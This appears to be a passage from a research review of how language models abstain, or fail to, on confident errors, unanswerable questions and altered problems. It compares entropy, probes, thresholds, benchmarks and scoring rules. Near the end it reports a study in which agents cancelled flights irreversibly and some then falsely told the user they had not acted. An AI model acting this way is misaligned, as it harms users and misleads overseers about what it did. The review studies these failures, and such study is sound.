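They also used the model's internal activations to measure how far each question was from ordinary data. Applying a stricter threshold to the more distant questions made little difference in their tests. They kept distance out of the risk score, partly because some questions resemble ordinary data and still get confident wrong answers. An altered riddle fits this description, because it differs from a very familiar text by only a word or two.

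### Adding a second score

If one score ranks confident errors badly, a second may help separate them from correct answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined entropy measures with a probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The probe reads the model's activations on the question, before the model writes an answer. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general trivia and two sets of medical questions.

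Many answers, including wrong ones, had semantic entropy at or near zero. This creates what Phillips and colleagues call a *risk floor*. Suppose all ten samples agree on 400 questions out of 1,000, and 60 of those answers are wrong. Semantic entropy gives all 400 the same score, so a threshold must accept all of them or none, and the system can't get below 15% risk without abstaining on everything. Ministral 8B had such a floor on one of the medical sets. When they set a strict target, the actual error rate stayed well above it.

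The probe gave different scores to answers with zero semantic entropy, and it often scored the wrong ones as riskier. On trivia, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral (0.82 against 0.75). The probe did better for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied at 0.75 for Gemma. Combining them usually improved the ranking of answers and brought actual risk closer to the target, but adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help on the harder medical set.

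This supports using a second signal to detect confident errors, but the probe may also fail on altered problems. It learns which questions the model tends to get right, and a famous riddle is likely to be one of them. If the Monday version produces similar activations, the probe will rate it safe too.

### Separate thresholds for the answer and the question

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) argues that one confidence score can't keep a system both from giving wrong answers to answerable questions and from answering questions that have no proper answer. Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters to see whether the same signals detect both kinds of failure.

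The first dataset, SelfAware, has answerable and unanswerable questions. Each model answered up to 150 of each kind and got between 28% and 42% of the answerable ones right. Wagner trained some simple classifiers on the model's internal activations and others on two measures of output confidence: the average log probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. The second dataset, CREPE, has questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, with a single value for the word-based classifier because that classifier doesn't depend on the model.

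| Signal | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Unanswerable question (SelfAware) | False premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Asking whether the model can answer | Not reported | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words in the question | Not reported | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Output confidence was useful for detecting wrong answers but almost useless for detecting questions that the models should not have answered. For questions with false premises, its accuracy was close to chance. The models were about as confident when they answered an unanswerable question as when they got an answerable one wrong.

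A classifier that saw only the words in the question scored 0.87 on SelfAware, which makes the near-perfect results for internal activations less impressive. Much of the signal is in the wording, because the dataset's unanswerable questions come from different sources than the answerable ones and use different vocabulary. CREPE draws both kinds of question from one source, and the word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on it. The 0.69 to 0.73 for internal activations on CREPE is therefore better evidence of what a probe can add beyond the wording.

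Wagner also tried a prompt that told models to point out any false assumption. Llama 3.1 8B then challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. When a probe chose which questions got that prompt, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. The probe therefore left more false premises unchallenged, but if false and sound premises were equally common, it would raise the share of challenges that were correct from 56% to 75%.

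The two-threshold system answers only if both the answerability score and the confidence score are high enough. Wagner required 90% confidence that the system would answer no more than 15% of unanswerable questions and no more than 50% of the answerable questions it would get wrong. The second limit is loose, but the datasets were too small to support a stricter one.

Llama 3.1 8B had only 16 correct answers. The two-threshold system met both limits and kept 12 of them (75%), compared with five (31%) for a single confidence threshold. A learned score that merged the two signals kept 13 (81%). According to the abstract, only the two-threshold system met both limits for the 14-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results show that a threshold on answerability alone also met them, keeping six of 17 correct answers instead of eight. For the other three models, the two-threshold system missed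 at least one limit. The results therefore support using a second signal more strongly than they support using two separate thresholds, although separate thresholds let a developer report each kind of risk. Wagner did not test semantic entropy.

An altered problem doesn't fit either of Wagner's categories exactly. The Monday version has a definite answer and no false premise, so it should pass an answerability threshold. The confidence threshold should stop the recalled answer about the horse, but only if the model assigns it lower confidence than it would a correct answer.

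Some altered problems fit Wagner's second category, such as Yan and colleagues' question about when two cars driving apart will meet. For these, the CREPE results suggest that output confidence would be a poor warning sign and that a probe might do somewhat better. For the Monday version, the system lacks a score for whether the answer addresses the question it was given. It could require a close enough match between the original question and its reconstruction as a third condition for answering, but the developer would need altered problems to set that threshold as well.

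## Whether models abstain when they should, and whether abstaining helps

With a threshold, software outside the model decides when to abstain. A model can also abstain on its own, for example by replying that it doesn't know or that none of the options is right. This would catch altered problems only if the model abstained more often when a detail had changed. In recent tests, some models abstained often and others almost never, but removing the right answer barely changed how often any of them did.

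In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from published Arctic research. Each question had two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct response. The models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of replies in which they abstained.

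| Model | Right answer offered | Right answer removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

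The models abstained on questions with no right answer 5 percentage points more often, on average, than on the others. After correcting for testing eight models, the difference was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra abstained on 74% of the questions with no right answer and 63% of the others, so its abstention distinguishes the two versions with an AUROC of only 0.56. The other seven models score between 0.51 and 0.55.

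Many of these abstentions were probably reasonable, because the questions are hard and a model that can't solve one can't detect that the right answer is missing from the options. Astra's published scores imply that when it answered a question with a right option, it was correct more than 90% of the time. It chose a wrong option on only about 3% of the questions with a right option, but on 26% of those without one. So it often seems to have identified the right answer when that was an option, but chosen a wrong one otherwise. That resembles substitution, although these are not familiar problems and no Arctic scientist checked them.

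In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They generated 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete the first task in each pair and abstain from the second, which has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a contradictory instruction. On average, 17 models completed 81% of the first tasks and correctly abstained on 59% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

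When the change introduced conflicting constraints, the models completed 90% of the original tasks but abstained on only 41% of the changed ones. Being able to do the original task did not help a model abstain on the changed one (the average correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10). Because the tasks were new, a general tendency to go ahead with a task explains the failures to abstain better than memory of a familiar task does. The same tendency could cause some of the errors on altered problems that have no solution.

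### How reasoning training affects abstention

The broadest test of abstention is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covers 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out necessary details, don't make clear what the asker wants or concern events after the model's training. The questions most similar to altered problems are school exercises changed so that they have no answer.

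Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed ignorance or uncertainty, added a caveat, or pointed out what made the question unanswerable. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies, and its verdicts were correct on 88% of a human-labelled sample. With this error rate, small differences between models mean little. The broad definition also suits altered problems poorly, because a reply that gives the recalled answer with a caveat could count as an abstention.

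Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and their abstention was worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training emphasised. With a longer reasoning budget, one of them, s1.1, answered more questions correctly but abstained no better, and on some datasets worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The researchers suspect that training models to produce correct final answers teaches them to give definite answers.

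A system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

The 24% figure comes from only two models, but later studies had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions again had more trouble abstaining, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. They also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a small online experiment.

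In *DeclineCraft* (2026), turning on thinking mode cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct abstentions from 45.0% to 6.7% when it had no retrieved documents. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models decline robot instructions they can't safely interpret, found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels.

Better training can reverse some of this loss. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small reasoning models, rewarding them for correct responses and penalizing them if they kept reasoning after establishing whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning traces became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions.

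Abstaining less may help on altered problems, since most of them have an answer. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96% of the answerable questions in *DeclineCraft*, up from 70% with thinking off, and its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 38.5%. A model that changed in this way could solve more altered problems while scoring worse on a test of abstention.

### Grading that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models rarely abstain because the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

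They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering pays only if the model is more than 90% sure.

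This explanation fits errors that come from ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for the birthday of one of them, it gave three different dates in three attempts. The explanation also fits a model that answers the Monday version of the cowboy riddle sometimes with the horse's name and sometimes with the calendar. Such a model could learn to use its uncertainty to decide when to abstain.

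It doesn't fit a model that misses the word "Monday". At a target of 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. If the model gives the horse answer a probability of 0.95, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so it should answer. The answer is wrong, so it loses 9 points. The penalty discourages guessing, but it doesn't prevent this error, because the model gives the wrong answer a high probability.

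Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to prompts that differ from the training text, rather than to guessing. Their example is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A model that answers "lead" has compared the materials instead of the weights, which is close to substitution.

Ordinary grading already gives the right answer to an altered problem (the calendar) a score of 1 and the familiar answer (the horse) a score of 0. The problem is more likely that standard tests contain few altered problems, so recalling the familiar answer lowers a model's score only slightly. Adding altered problems to training and tests might reduce substitution under either scoring rule.

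The more often models are unsure when they give recalled answers, the more substitution the incentive to guess could explain. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, most errors on facts that a model knew were made with certainty below the cutoff. If the same is true of recalled answers, the incentive could account for many of them, but those tests used factual questions rather than altered problems.

### Abstention that the prompt produces

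Rewarding abstention has its own risk, because a model may abstain for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Adding it to questions with four options had little effect.

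Ling and colleagues then repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, this time without the "Unknown" option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", produced almost as many abstentions. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

They conclude that the models abstained on problems they could solve. This is true of some problems, but the models' 66% accuracy on them when forced to choose true or false is not far above chance. If a model either solves a problem or guesses at random, a score of 66% means that it solved about a third of them. The "Unknown" option also caused more abstentions on problems the models were likely to get wrong. The models got 79% of all the problems right when they had to choose true or false, but their scores imply that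 they got about 91% right among those they still answered when "Unknown" was available.

The same thing could happen with altered problems. Suppose a developer adds "this question may have been changed" to a prompt, and abstention on altered riddles rises from 5% to 40%. If abstention on the original riddles also rises to 40%, the model is no better at detecting the changes. To find out, the developer has to give the model both versions with the same prompt and compare the rates. Wagner's prompt about false assumptions largely failed this comparison, because it also led a model to challenge more than half of the sound premises.

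### What to do with a suspect answer

Even when a model is right to abstain, the user goes without an answer that the model might find on a second attempt. But a second attempt could also repeat the mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

A model can use a second attempt to check the question instead of answering it again. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested this on 91 fictional tax cases, each asking how much someone owes. They made 108 contradictory versions by inserting a sentence that conflicts with a stated fact. One version says that Alice and Bob file their taxes separately and also that they file jointly. In the prompt, they told the models to return no number if the facts didn't determine the answer.

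In a separate call, the same model was given the same case and asked whether its facts were complete and consistent. If the model reported a contradiction, the software withheld the answer. The table covers the four models that were accurate on the original cases. Its figures are percentages, except for the accuracy lost, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Gave the original answer despite the contradiction | Abstained when solving | Found the contradiction when checking | Original cases wrongly flagged | Accuracy lost on original cases |
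|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 1 | 77 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63 | 15 | 75 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 5 | 80 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68 | 0 | 83 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The models could usually find the contradiction when asked to look for it, but they seldom reported it when asked for a number. Running the solver three times and abstaining when the answers differed would have flagged only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. This is a poor test of repeated sampling, because Sadowski and Chudziak ran most of the models at temperature zero, where repeated answers rarely differ.

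The same check would not work unchanged on the cowboy riddle. A tax case with two filing statuses contradicts itself, but the Monday version of the riddle is consistent and complete, so a correct check would pass it. The developer would have to ask whether the problem resembles a well-known one and, if so, what differs. The check's wording also matters a great deal. In the tax test, the models labelled 80% of the sound cases as missing information, and the method worked only because the software ignored that label.

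A check that identifies the changed detail can be used to prompt a new answer as well as to trigger an abstention. GPT-5 mini, for example, named both of Alice and Bob's filing statuses. For the riddle, a second prompt could tell the model that the cowboy leaves on Friday in the familiar version but on Monday in this one, and ask it to answer again. Sadowski and Chudziak didn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who showed o1 the original problem and assured it that the altered wording was correct. It improved but still failed half the time. Telling the model what changed might work better, since o1 had to find the difference itself.

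More reasoning without such a hint looks less promising. When Yan and colleagues turned on thinking in two models, scores on altered problems barely changed. More reasoning is also likely to reduce abstention, so it may undermine a system that relies on both.

Passing the question to another model helps if the two models make different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Claude Opus 4.6 on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, so sending Opus's suspect answers to Gemini would probably have corrected many of them. But the two models did about equally well on the original riddles, so a developer would have had to test them on altered problems to see a reason to choose Gemini.

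Asking the user is most useful when the changed detail might be a typing error. "Did you mean that he leaves on Monday?" takes a second to answer and settles which problem the user wants solved. In a clinical case, the system could ask the doctor to confirm the finding that points away from the usual diagnosis. *AgentAbstain* doesn't show how well models ask such questions, because it counted both requests for clarification and refusals as abstaining.

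They do show that a system has to raise any question with the user before it takes a step it can't undo. Several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took the critical action and then told the user they hadn't.

### The cost of false alarms

Recall gives the right answer on a familiar problem, so a false alarm puts a correct answer at risk. Familiar problems are likely to be far more common than altered ones. Suppose a system receives 9,900 familiar problems and 100 altered ones, and correctly answers all of the familiar ones and half of the altered ones. Suppose also that a check flags 80% of the altered problems and 5% of the familiar ones, which is close to the rates for GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5 on the tax cases.

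The check then flags 80 altered problems and 495 familiar ones. Only 40 of these 575 answers are wrong, so abstaining on all of them withholds about 13 right answers for every wrong one. By Chow's rule, abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than 14 times as bad as no answer, which might be true for a diagnosis but is unlikely for a riddle.

A second attempt does less harm than abstaining. If it corrects half of the 40 wrong answers, the system gets more answers right overall as long as it spoils fewer than 20 of the 535 right ones, or just under 4%. Yan and colleagues' assurance that the wording was correct, given without the original problem, lowered scores on the originals by about three points, so even a mild prompt could use up most of that margin.

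Reducing false alarms does more to make abstaining worthwhile than catching a few extra errors does. If the check flagged only 0.5% of the familiar problems, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and abstaining would be worthwhile even if a wrong answer were only slightly more than three times as bad as no answer. Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash had false-alarm rates of about 0.5% or lower, though these were measured on only 91 tax cases.

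A developer can control this rate without collecting any altered problems. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, do so for a detector that counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in a reasoning trace. They run the model on n well-posed problems and record the highest density of these phrases in each trace. To keep false alarms at or below a rate α, they sort these values from lowest to highest and set the threshold at number

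k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 problems and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 990th value. If the phrases become denser than that on a new question, the system stops the model and can then summarise the uncertainty, ask the user or abstain.

The phrases are unlikely to appear in a trace where the model confidently explains the horse. But the same calculation works for other scores, including the mismatch between a question and its reconstruction, and familiar problems for setting the threshold are easy to find. The calculation limits only false alarms, and the limit holds as long as later familiar problems resemble those in the sample. A developer would still need altered problems to measure how many recalled answers the detector catches.
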